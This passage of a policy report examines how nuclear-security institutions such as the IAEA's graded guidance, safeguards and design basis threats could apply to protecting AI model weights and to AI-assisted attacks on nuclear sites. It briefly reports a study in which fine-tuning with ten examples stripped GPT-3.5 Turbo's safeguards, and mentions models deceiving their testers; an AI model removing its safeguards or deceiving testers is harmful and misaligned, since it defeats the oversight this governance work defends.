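2. The institutes share information and agree on good testing practice.
3. Governments turn this into common standards at international AI summits.
4. A new agency monitors whether companies and states follow the standards, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised.
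5. The agency tries out inspections of the largest data centres.

The first three phases resemble the way states write IAEA guidance. The last two resemble safeguards. Belfield backs them with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which participating states would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not comply. This follows the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

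Belfield uses "safeguards" for all the common standards, including RAND's security levels for model weights. The IAEA has no power to monitor compliance in nuclear security, though he writes that it monitors both the safety and security of power plants to see whether companies and states comply. This matters for his plan because governments that accept advice on locks and staff vetting have not agreed to let foreigners inspect their data centres. He recognises how difficult inspections are, and points out that the IAEA took until the early 1970s to settle its model inspection agreement.

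Belfield compares his agency with an International AI Organisation proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023. Their organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, while Belfield's would monitor companies and data centres directly. Certifying jurisdictions looks more promising for security, because reviewers could check whether a country has an independent regulator and adequate rules without learning where any company keeps its weights. This would be stricter than IPPAS, because a country could fail, but less intrusive than a foreign inspection of each site.

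In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI" and examines how IAEA analysts work. They evaluate a state's nuclear programme by comparing its declarations with inspection results and other information, such as news reports and satellite images. Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools they use and considers how technically hard each would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would support it and how long it would take. She discusses three in detail.

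| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, updated twice a day | Public database of model releases, research, company statements, leaks and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra reports by developers on misuse, audits and test attacks | Medium, because companies have to agree |
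| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an authority that can demand it |

The ratings depend mainly on whose consent each tool needs, so the easiest tool also reveals the least about what companies keep secret. The voluntary reports would be the most useful for security, since other developers could learn from a failed theft. A hardware list could reveal a hidden training cluster but not the theft of model weights, because a spy can copy them without removing any chips.

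Krawec's tools all come from safeguards. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) instead draws parallels between the IAEA's approach to nuclear safety and AI regulation. The IAEA's safety standards are closer in form to security guidance than safeguards are, because they are also voluntary for states. But they cover accidents, so they would help more with accidental model failures than with theft of a model by spies.

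*Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also favours an agency that would help countries more than police them. The agency would align national policies, share information and train officials in countries with less AI expertise. Training would also matter for security, since a country can host a large data centre long before it has anyone who can inspect it.

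### The Chatham House objection

Much of the criticism of the nuclear analogy repeats points from *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by Chatham House, a British policy institute. Afina and Lewis argue that governments created the IAEA out of a deep and well-founded fear of nuclear war, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do. In June 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and they worried that talk of such a risk was drawing attention away from harms to minorities and other vulnerable people.

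Afina and Lewis also argue that nuclear inspection depends on physics. Tiny traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can expose a secret weapons programme. AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses, and anyone can download an open-source model. They conclude that safeguards and verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

They prefer several other models:

- The US Food and Drug Administration suggests a staged launch for AI products, with audits and risk assessments.
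- A European Union laboratory checks methods for detecting genetically modified food and feed, and Afina and Lewis see it as a useful pattern for some AI controls.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could inspire an international body that gathers evidence for governments.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, combines standards with regulations that governments revise at regular conferences.

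Belfield replies that governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce the evidence the critics want. He adds that although a trained model may be intangible, training is a physical process that governments can monitor much as they monitor uranium enrichment. He also considers the IAEA's record a success. Afina and Lewis agree, calling its safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

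Backovsky and Bryson make the same point about physical infrastructure in *Going Nuclear?* and add that, besides inspecting, the IAEA coordinates technical work and helps states use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. They credit its success to a secretariat with technical skill and political independence. In 2003, for example, the IAEA's director general contradicted the United States at the Security Council over weapons in Iraq. Any body that reviews a powerful country's AI security would need the same independence.

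Belfield's answer works well for training but less well for theft, because a thief can run a stolen model on far fewer chips than it took to train. On theft, Afina and Lewis have the better argument against inspection. Their objection is much weaker against security guidance, which is meant for known companies that want to protect models they already have, and so does not depend on finding hidden ones.

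Some of their alternatives would also help with that. Auditors badly need a body, modeled on the food laboratory, that checks whether tests of AI security give reliable results. A launch process like the one for drugs would help less, because a spy can steal a model months before its release.

### What a graded guide for AI could contain

A security guide for AI could use the IAEA's four tiers. The contents below are an illustration, and the security levels are RAND's.

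| Tier | Possible contents | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | The state describes the threat and appoints an independent regulator. The developer protects its models and answers for its suppliers | Every ten years |
| Recommendations | A table linking tested capabilities to security levels, with the minimum measures for each | Every year |
| Implementing guides | How to write a threat statement, vet staff, divide duties with a data-centre company and rehearse a theft | Every two years |
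| Technical guidance | How to limit outgoing data, protect encryption keys, test logs and confine AI agents | Whenever attackers find a new method |

The second tier would be the hardest to agree on. It might recommend at least SL3 for a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Governments could accept the table while disagreeing about how to test the models. A company that trained a model in one country and ran it in another would at least know that both countries used the same scale.

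States could publish the first three tiers and restrict some of the technical guidance, since a spy who read how to find a hidden data channel would also learn which channels the defenders know about. But if only a few governments could read the restricted guidance, smaller countries with large data centres would have to trust what those governments told them.

Peer review could begin with the regulator. A visiting team would read the national rules, ask how inspectors check compliance and watch an exercise with a dummy model file. It would not need to see real weights or a network diagram of the company that holds them. The state could later invite the team into a data centre, but this would require more trust than in the nuclear field, because a visitor's own intelligence service may want the model.

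The guide should also cover what happens after a theft. According to the IAEA, the amended Convention requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, to help recover stolen nuclear material. The agency also runs a database of trafficking and other incidents, and 131 states were contributing to it voluntarily in 2016. Governments could use an AI version to warn each other what a stolen model can do.

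### Who could issue it

Some international advice already exists. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, with the support of agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They do not grade models or specify which attackers a developer should withstand.

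General standards leave the same gap. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses suitable controls, and an auditor can certify that it has done so. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. A foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights of a company that holds both certificates. The NIST overlay for SL5 is far more specific, but it is a draft from a private task force, and the EU Code applies only to companies that sign it.

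The network of AI safety institutes has more of the relevant expertise. Belfield lists its founders as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They agreed to form it in 2024, mainly to cooperate on testing models. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institutes' testers are well suited to write the part of a grading table that covers model capabilities, but they would need security specialists for the rest.

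An international body also needs permission to set standards. Backovsky and Bryson describe how the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members when they wrote in 2023, lacked it. The first Trump administration had insisted that its founding terms rule out both developing high-level norms or policy and any work on national defence. The steering committee took this to mean that the partnership's experts, who included Bryson, could not study AI governance at all. An organisation with the same terms could not recommend protection against foreign intelligence services.

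The most practical arrangement would be for national cybersecurity agencies and the AI institutes to write the guide together, and for ISO/IEC committees to turn its stable parts into standards that auditors can use. The ITU would bring in far more countries, including China and Russia, but its members would have to agree on advice about stopping one another's spies. A new agency might do better in the long run, but governments would first need years to negotiate its powers and budget.

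China is the hardest country to include. Belfield thinks an International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of political hostility, the chip controls and fears of espionage. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

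Neither government will help the other keep out its own spies, but both lose if criminals steal a model that could help them attack banks or make a biological weapon. The two governments could therefore start by discussing protection against criminal groups and disloyal employees, roughly up to SL3, and by promising to warn each other of such thefts. The United States helped Russia guard its nuclear material after the Cold War for much the same reason. The United States and its allies could keep the advice for SL4 and SL5 among themselves.

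## Who is responsible when an AI model could help attack a nuclear facility?

Guidance on preventing the theft of a model does not stop a paying customer from using the model to prepare an attack. The AI developer controls the model and the nuclear operator controls the site, but each knows little about the other's business. The two industries had hardly discussed the problem with each other before 2025, according to Case Lackner and Kara.

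### The Vienna Center study

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation, worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, to bring AI companies and nuclear security experts together online in July and October 2025. The organisers consulted other experts separately. Case Lackner, a former senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Kara, an AI safety researcher, published the results that December.

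Case Lackner and Kara considered only the worst outcomes, which are theft of Category I material and sabotage that causes more radiological harm than the state will tolerate. They left out weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear sites themselves use. A month later, VCDNP (2026) covered AI and connected devices inside nuclear facilities.

The focus on sites also avoided a problem with secrecy. Getting the nuclear material would be the hardest step for terrorists who want a crude device, so experts can discuss how to protect that material without mentioning secret weapon designs.

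### What the experts worried about

The experts' main concern was that a model can quickly collect and analyse large amounts of public information. Nuclear companies and regulators publish licence applications, environmental studies and other technical documents, which are too long and specialised for most criminals to use. A model could help a less capable group understand them. The experts thought this would mostly help attackers choose a target and plan, and would mainly make existing kinds of attack easier rather than creating new ones. At the most dangerous sites, attackers would probably still have to get inside.

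Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift through a lot of data. If older tools already gave attackers most of this help, operators should have been preparing for it for years, and today's developers have added little to the risk.

A trial could test the expert opinions reported in the study. One group of testers would get the newest model, another an older model and a third only a search engine, and each would try to work out sensitive facts about a fictitious site. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the newest model adds, without exposing a real plant.

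Models have improved since the meetings, at least in computer security. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He thought small operators with weak defences were especially exposed. A guarded nuclear plant is a different kind of target, and a software test gives little evidence about whether anyone could physically break into one.

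### Who should do what

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the AI and nuclear industries must assess the risks together and share responsibility for reducing them, but most of the burden will fall on the nuclear industry. They divide the work roughly as follows.

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters, and explain what the models can do |
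| Nuclear regulators and operators | Assume that attackers may have a frontier model's help, and make sure the protection is still adequate |
| Governments | Reconsider how much information to publish, and the balance between physical and computer security |

The split is uneven partly because developers cannot foresee every misuse. Nuclear sites differ, many of their details are secret, and customers use models in many ways. Only the operator and its regulator know a site well enough to judge what an attacker could do there with a model's help. Users can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, and some developers may not build in any. Operators therefore have to prepare for attackers who use models without safeguards.

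Developers can still do part of the work. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models, then gave the company a list of warning signs written so that it could be shared outside the classified system.

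Anthropic reports that, in a test on hundreds of invented conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052), whereas in real use nearly all are harmless. If the test had 400 conversations, only about 108 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a one-in-three chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

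The classifier screens for questions about developing nuclear weapons. Questions about a nuclear site would be harder to sort, because a student, a journalist and a worried neighbour might all ask how a local plant works. A developer could block more of the dangerous questions if it had a list of each plant's secrets, but that list would be worth stealing. The NNSA's approach of sharing warning signs without revealing the underlying secrets is safer, though each country would have to prepare its own list of warning signs.

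### The Frontier Model Forum's view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) calls AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats and also focuses on how models could gather and combine information. It draws on the same series of workshops as the Vienna study, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

The update is less definite about who should act. Developers could remove some information from training data or add classifiers, and the nuclear industry could limit what models can find. The forum says it is very uncertain which further measures are needed and which industry is best placed to take them. But it suggests that testing and strengthening nuclear sites may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do. That would leave the nuclear side with most of the work, as in the Vienna study.

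The forum argues persuasively that knowledge about a nuclear site is dangerous mainly because it might help someone get past the site's security, whereas the answer to a biology question can be dangerous in itself if it is a recipe for a weapon. Developers also can't set sensible capability thresholds without realistic threat information, most of which is secret.

The forum is also counting on the nuclear industry's "mature security frameworks", but these are less mature for computers than for fences and guards. NS Energy's *Playing catch-upon cyber safety* reports that Chatham House made the same assessment. Sellafield, a British nuclear fuel site, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over gaps in its cybersecurity between 2019 and 2023, after inspectors had repeatedly raised concerns. Chatham House saw only a small possibility that a computer attack could cause a meltdown, because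 reactors have several layers of protection. Even so, relying mainly on the industry's computer security to defend against AI-assisted attacks looks risky.

### What should the nuclear industry publish?

People who live near a planned reactor need to know what its owner intends to build. They can read the application, hire an engineer to check it and challenge it in court, and they may find a fault that the owner and the regulator missed. Keeping documents secret from attackers also keeps them from these residents.

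This openness carried less risk when readers had to request paper files and piece them together by hand. Regulators could then decide document by document what to keep secret. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security* argues that this no longer works, because AI can help adversaries reconstruct sensitive information from scattered unclassified data, even when each document is harmless on its own.

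Regulators should judge a new document alongside what is already public. Before publishing it, they could use a capable model on a secure computer to check what the documents reveal together, then remove any details that would help an attacker. They would have to repeat the check as models improve, since a document that was safe to publish in 2026 might not be safe in 2028.

Withdrawing old documents would achieve much less. Copies survive in archives, and developers may already have trained models on them. Several countries also have reactors of the same design, so one regulator's secrecy may not help much if another publishes similar documents. Operators should assume that attackers know everything that has ever been public, and focus on protecting information about new buildings and about arrangements they can change.

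The public can judge a plant without seeing every detail. A regulator could publish how much radiation an accident might release and whether the plant passed its inspections, while independent experts with security clearance read the rest on the residents' behalf. Residents would have to trust those experts, so they should have a say in choosing them.

AI companies face the same dilemma. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum publishes material from this work only after careful expert review, because the material could help attackers. This precaution is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to check the evidence for a division of duties that affects them.

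### Planning without a checklist

Case Lackner and Kara reject a "static, checklist approach" because a list written for one generation of models may not cover what the next generation can do. They offer five elements as a starting point for national planning.

| Element | What it means for planners |
|---|---|
| Data security | Manage information on the assumption that models can combine it |
| A systems approach | Analyse physical protection, computer security and safety together |
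| Cybersecurity | Prepare for attackers whose AI tools can write code and act with growing independence |
| Supply chain | Check more carefully that suppliers are who they claim to be |
| Manipulation of staff | Train employees to recognise AI-assisted deception, and use AI to detect it |

The study leaves each state to decide how much of this it needs, in line with the graded approach. For example, a small research reactor would hardly need its own AI specialists if the regulator employed some to cover every site.

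A state can revise its design basis threat (DBT) faster than the IAEA can revise its guidance, but not every time a company releases a model. Describing what attackers know instead of which software they use can reduce the need for revisions.

For example, suppose three routes lead to the same target, and the site's protection would stop 90, 85 and 60 per cent of attacks on them. Attackers who chose a route at random would fail about 78 per cent of the time, but well-informed attackers would choose the weakest route and fail only 60 per cent. An operator that had been counting on attackers' ignorance would have overestimated its protection by about 18 percentage points, while one that had always judged its site by the weakest route would see no change, however good the attackers' model was.

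A design basis threat could therefore require operators to assume that attackers have found and understood everything public about the site. Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key.

This assumption would not cover every effect of AI. Drafters may have dropped a group from the DBT because it couldn't plan a complicated attack, but a model might now help it do so. Computer attacks and attempts to deceive staff may also change quickly. A government could put these matters in a short annex and review it every six months, or sooner if someone published the weights of a much more capable model. The annex should include only measures an operator can change quickly, such as software updates and staff training. Vaults and other structures that take a long time to build still need a margin for future attackers.

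Experts disagree about how far ahead AI progress can be forecast to set such a margin. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025) describes a December 2025 panel whose speakers said that nobody can accurately predict future advances in AI. Meserole is more optimistic. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos later reached 93. A forecast that close is good enough to start planning a year ahead, although it covered only one test, which was unrelated to nuclear sites.

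### Is this fair to nuclear operators?

Nuclear operators did not build the models and earn nothing from selling them. If a new model forces a plant to spend more on security, the cost is an externality that falls on the plant's owner or its electricity customers.

The AI industry also helped produce the study that supports this division. The Frontier Model Forum funded the workshops, and VCDNP lists Kara as the forum's AI safety manager at the December panel. According to the forum's *Our mission*, member companies pay for the forum and have representatives on its board. The members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all benefit if nuclear operators do most of the work. The study says that its findings are the authors' own, and Case Lackner's career was in nuclear security. The funding is still a good reason for a government to pay for the next study.

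The argument about open-weight models holds regardless of who paid for the study. But some of the forum's members, including Meta, have published open-weight models, so developers are partly responsible for the problem that puts the burden on operators.

The operator has to do most of the protecting because only it controls the site, but it doesn't have to pay for all of it. Governments could charge AI developers a fee and spend it on computer security at nuclear sites. The fee should cover only the extra cost that AI causes, since operators already had a duty to strengthen their weakest routes. That cost will be hard to calculate while experts disagree about how much the newest models add. Public money alone may not be enough, since NTI (2025) reports that most countries outside the United States are cutting their funding for nuclear security.

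Developers could also contribute expertise. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already give selected defenders access to advanced models to fix weaknesses first. These programmes are voluntary, and developers decide who gets access. A firmer arrangement would give nuclear regulators access to a model with much stronger abilities some weeks before its release, so that regulators could test what it could infer from public documents.

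Case Lackner and Kara recommend a looser arrangement of regular informal meetings at which nobody attributes what anyone says. These meetings would help people share sensitive information, which is useful when few experts currently understand both fields, but they would not oblige a developer to do anything. The nuclear operator's share of the work is already a condition of its licence, and a regulator can punish it for falling short. The developer would need a written duty, and someone to enforce it, before the two could be said to share responsibility.

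## Which differences between nuclear material and AI models obstruct the transfer?

Lawmakers could copy a developer's duties from nuclear law, but some nuclear rules depend on facts about plutonium that aren't true of software. Requiring operators to weigh their stock is useless when the stock is a file, but requiring them to vet the people with access to it may work just as well.

### What researchers have compared

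*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, then added works cited by those she found. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She left out arguments for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

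The works cover four problem areas: how scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology in the 1930s and 1940s, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

Nuclear security hardly features in the works Hatz summarises. She gives no count, but only about three clearly deal with theft or sabotage. Ding studies how the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with Russia and China. Stein and colleagues look at the cybersecurity of nuclear facilities in a study of who should audit AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include the protection of model weights in a wider strategy for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. The search terms Hatz lists include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but nothing on physical protection, so she may have missed some relevant work.

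Critics of the analogy usually point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and uncertain. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which past mistakes to avoid, and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss.

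That is a good defence of the literature she reviewed, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants to copy a particular rule. Hatz herself says that direct transfer requires closer similarity. It is therefore useful to ask which nuclear instruments stop working because of each difference.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers get around export controls. One network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

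If Horowitz and Kahn are right, conditions on chip exports will be a weak way to spread security standards. But their argument, like the Chatham House objection to inspections, does not affect a known company's duty to protect its own models.

### Copying a model cannot be undone

Copying makes nuclear-style accounting much weaker and also removes a later chance to stop the thief. A group that steals plutonium still has to smuggle it and build a bomb, and police informers or customs officers with radiation detectors may catch the group before it finishes. Model weights give off no radiation and can cross a border over the internet, and a thief with enough chips can start using the weights the same day.

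The company's own boundary is therefore the last place where anyone can reliably stop the theft. Staff can still cut the connection until the whole file has left, and part of a model is of little use. Once the copy is complete, the theft can't be undone, much as sabotage can't be undone once the explosives go off. Detection, delay and response still work for AI, but only if they stop the theft before that point.

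Theft of model weights may have worse consequences than deliberate publication. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release models carefully. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who stole weights would not disclose it.

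One reply, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to keep the weights only in the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others. The aim is to let outsiders monitor how the model is used. They would have to monitor every running copy, so a single escaped copy would defeat the scheme.

The data centres that train and serve the largest models are hard to hide, so a regulator can find them and send inspectors. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips that run most AI, in only 30 countries. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance.

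Developers can also make a stolen copy less useful. Gekker and colleagues suggest protecting weights through hardware. If the weights were readable only inside approved chips, a thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it without the keys. Developers could also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, although the model may also lose some useful abilities. Research reactors offer a precedent, because many have replaced highly enriched uranium with fuel that is much less useful for a bomb.

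### When a similar model is free to download

No company gives away plutonium, but several AI developers publish models that are only months behind the best. Researchers measure this lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as the open one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this for general ability, as does *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in skill at computer attacks, as does *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry.

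| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to late May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Computer attacks, models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Computer attacks, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

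The true lag may be longer than the table shows. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month lag nearly eight months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter American rules on renting chips and other factors could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

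Securing a model achieves less if a similar one soon becomes public. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and another developer makes a similar one available for download on 1 July. Someone who steals the first model on the day it is finished gains a six-month lead over people who wait for the download, but a theft on 1 June gains only one month. Protection is therefore most valuable before release and soon afterwards, and the required level should fall once a comparable model is public.

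Secure buildings are still useful while open models trail closed ones, because leading companies will always hold a model that nobody can download, and the same building can protect each new model in turn. AISI also describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time for people who defend computer networks, and a criminal group that stole the newest model would take that time away. But if the lag shrank to a few weeks, the expense of SL4 would be hard to justify.

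A graded system would also have to deal with publication. A regulator that requires SL4 protection for a model can hardly let the developer post the weights online, so a strict grade amounts to a ban on open release. The developer might object that a similar model is already public and that releasing its own would add little risk. Bengio and colleagues call this added risk the marginal risk and warn that small increases can accumulate. If eight successive releases each raised the risk by 10 per cent, the total would more than double.

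*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and tied to physical assets that governments can monitor. A frontier model is expensive and tied to such assets while it stays with its developer, but it is no longer tied to them once anyone can download it. For AI that is risky but accessible, the paper suggests genetic engineering as a precedent instead.

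### Customers have to reach the model

Nuclear power companies sell electricity, which doesn't help customers make plutonium, but AI companies sell access to the potentially dangerous model itself. Horowitz and Kahn stress that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that companies make money by distributing it widely. Restricting a model to a few vetted users would destroy most of its value.

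The rules on access to the weights still largely apply despite this objection, since customers can use a model without having its weights. But nuclear security offers little help against customers who misuse the model itself. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its own model on the answers or reasoning of a better one, without having to break into a data centre. The resulting model may be weaker than the original. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe Chinese companies have made great progress this way, though several of the companies deny it.

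Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. That model is old and newer services may be harder to attack, but guarding the data centre would not have prevented this. An AI security plan therefore needs a section on customers, which nuclear plans lack, with identity checks and alarms for suspicious patterns of questions.

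### Companies are racing each other

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, so private ownership is no obstacle in itself. Competition between AI companies is a bigger obstacle. A power plant that closes for a month to improve its security loses a month's income but can sell electricity as before when it reopens, whereas a rival may overtake an AI company that stops for a month.

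Competition weakens a regulator's power to approve security before training. If every domestic developer faces the same approval deadline, none gains an advantage at home, but foreign developers can still move ahead during the wait. Competition also discourages companies from telling one another about security failures, because a rival could use the information to win customers. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid much of that problem. Competition does less damage to the protection of weights, since companies want to keep rivals, among others, from getting them.

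History gives some reason to think foreign governments could accept similar rules. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Security rules require much less, because each country keeps its models and only has to protect them. A Chinese developer that followed such rules would protect itself from American spies as well as criminals.

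### Experts disagree about the danger

Hiroshima showed how dangerous nuclear weapons are, but no comparable event has settled how dangerous AI is. Horowitz and Kahn consider it uncertain whether AI's risk of helping people build weapons of mass destruction is real or hypothetical. They note that having more physicists with doctorates could also help a country get such weapons, yet governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. Bengio and colleagues also disagree among themselves about how severe AI's risks may become, though they mostly agree that methods for managing those risks are improving but still insufficient.

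The disagreement hinders grading most. A government can't easily decide how much protection a model needs when its advisers disagree about what a thief could do with it, and measuring the model's abilities is a separate difficulty. The disagreement affects the threat statement less, because an intelligence service can judge which foreign agencies want a model without first deciding whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

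Nuclear security also guards against something that has never happened, since no terrorist group has built a nuclear explosive, but physicists know what would follow if one did. A better reply for AI is that people who doubt the catastrophe may still want to prevent the theft of model weights. Gekker and colleagues warn that a rival country could wipe out years of technological advantage by stealing them. That is a good reason to keep out foreign intelligence services, but a weaker one for expensive protection against terrorists.

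Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a fair objection to drawing a single line between harmless and dangerous models, but a weaker one to a graded approach, which is designed to handle differences of degree.

### Rules go out of date

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Nuclear regulators seldom face so severe a dilemma, because plutonium won't be more dangerous next year than it is now.

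Rapid AI progress causes the most trouble for fixed tables and detailed lists. If governments revised a table of model grades every January and open models stayed four months behind the best models, anyone could download an equivalent of January's best model by May, but the table would still require the same protection for that model for another eight months. Setting protection too low is more dangerous. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, and a table adopted in March could have set the protection for those models too low.

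Rules about people and copies go out of date more slowly, because a company has to know who can copy its weights whatever the model can do. Mock thefts also stay useful, because the testers can use the latest tools each time. If a table of grades is unavoidable, the regulator needs the power to change a grade between editions.

### Secrecy can hide mistakes

A company that keeps its model from spies also keeps it from outside researchers who might find something wrong with it. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that publishing a model lets more people test it for flaws, although there is no guarantee that they will find them.

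Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, according to a study by Ord that Hatz reviews. Ord concludes that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if it were as well guarded as Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, argue that secrecy can damage discussion inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation depends on. A company that keeps its work secret could lose outside criticism and still lose its ideas to spies.

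Secrecy should therefore cover as little as possible. The weights and the details of their protection need to be secret, but most results of safety tests don't. Outside researchers could work on a secure cluster and take away their findings after a check. A public body should choose the researchers, because the company might invite only friendly ones. The company should be able to remove details that would help an attacker, but not results that embarrass it.

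Open models are a partial substitute for researchers. They are usually less than a year behind the frontier, so they can help answer many questions about how models work, but not whether a company's newest model deceives its testers.

### Heavy rules favour large companies

Much of the cost of strong security is the same for companies of any size. If a secure site costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns $200 million. A large company might even welcome strict rules because they keep competitors out.

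Grading helps, since most small companies don't build the most dangerous models. Gomes notes that the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities only above 10²⁵ FLOP, so smaller models may avoid the strictest duties. But a small company that does build a dangerous model can't be exempted because it is poor, just as a small laboratory can't be exempted from protecting its plutonium.

It would be better for several small developers to share the cost of renting space in a data centre that a regulator had already approved. The shared site would be a more attractive target, so the operator would have to keep its tenants' models separate, but this would still be cheaper than asking every company to build its own data centre.

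### Could restricting access make AI less safe?

Gomes argues that governments which restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative may make the danger harder to see. He expects people to use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers that Western rules don't cover. Most countries can't train frontier models, so for many of them open weights are one of the few ways to run advanced AI under their own control.

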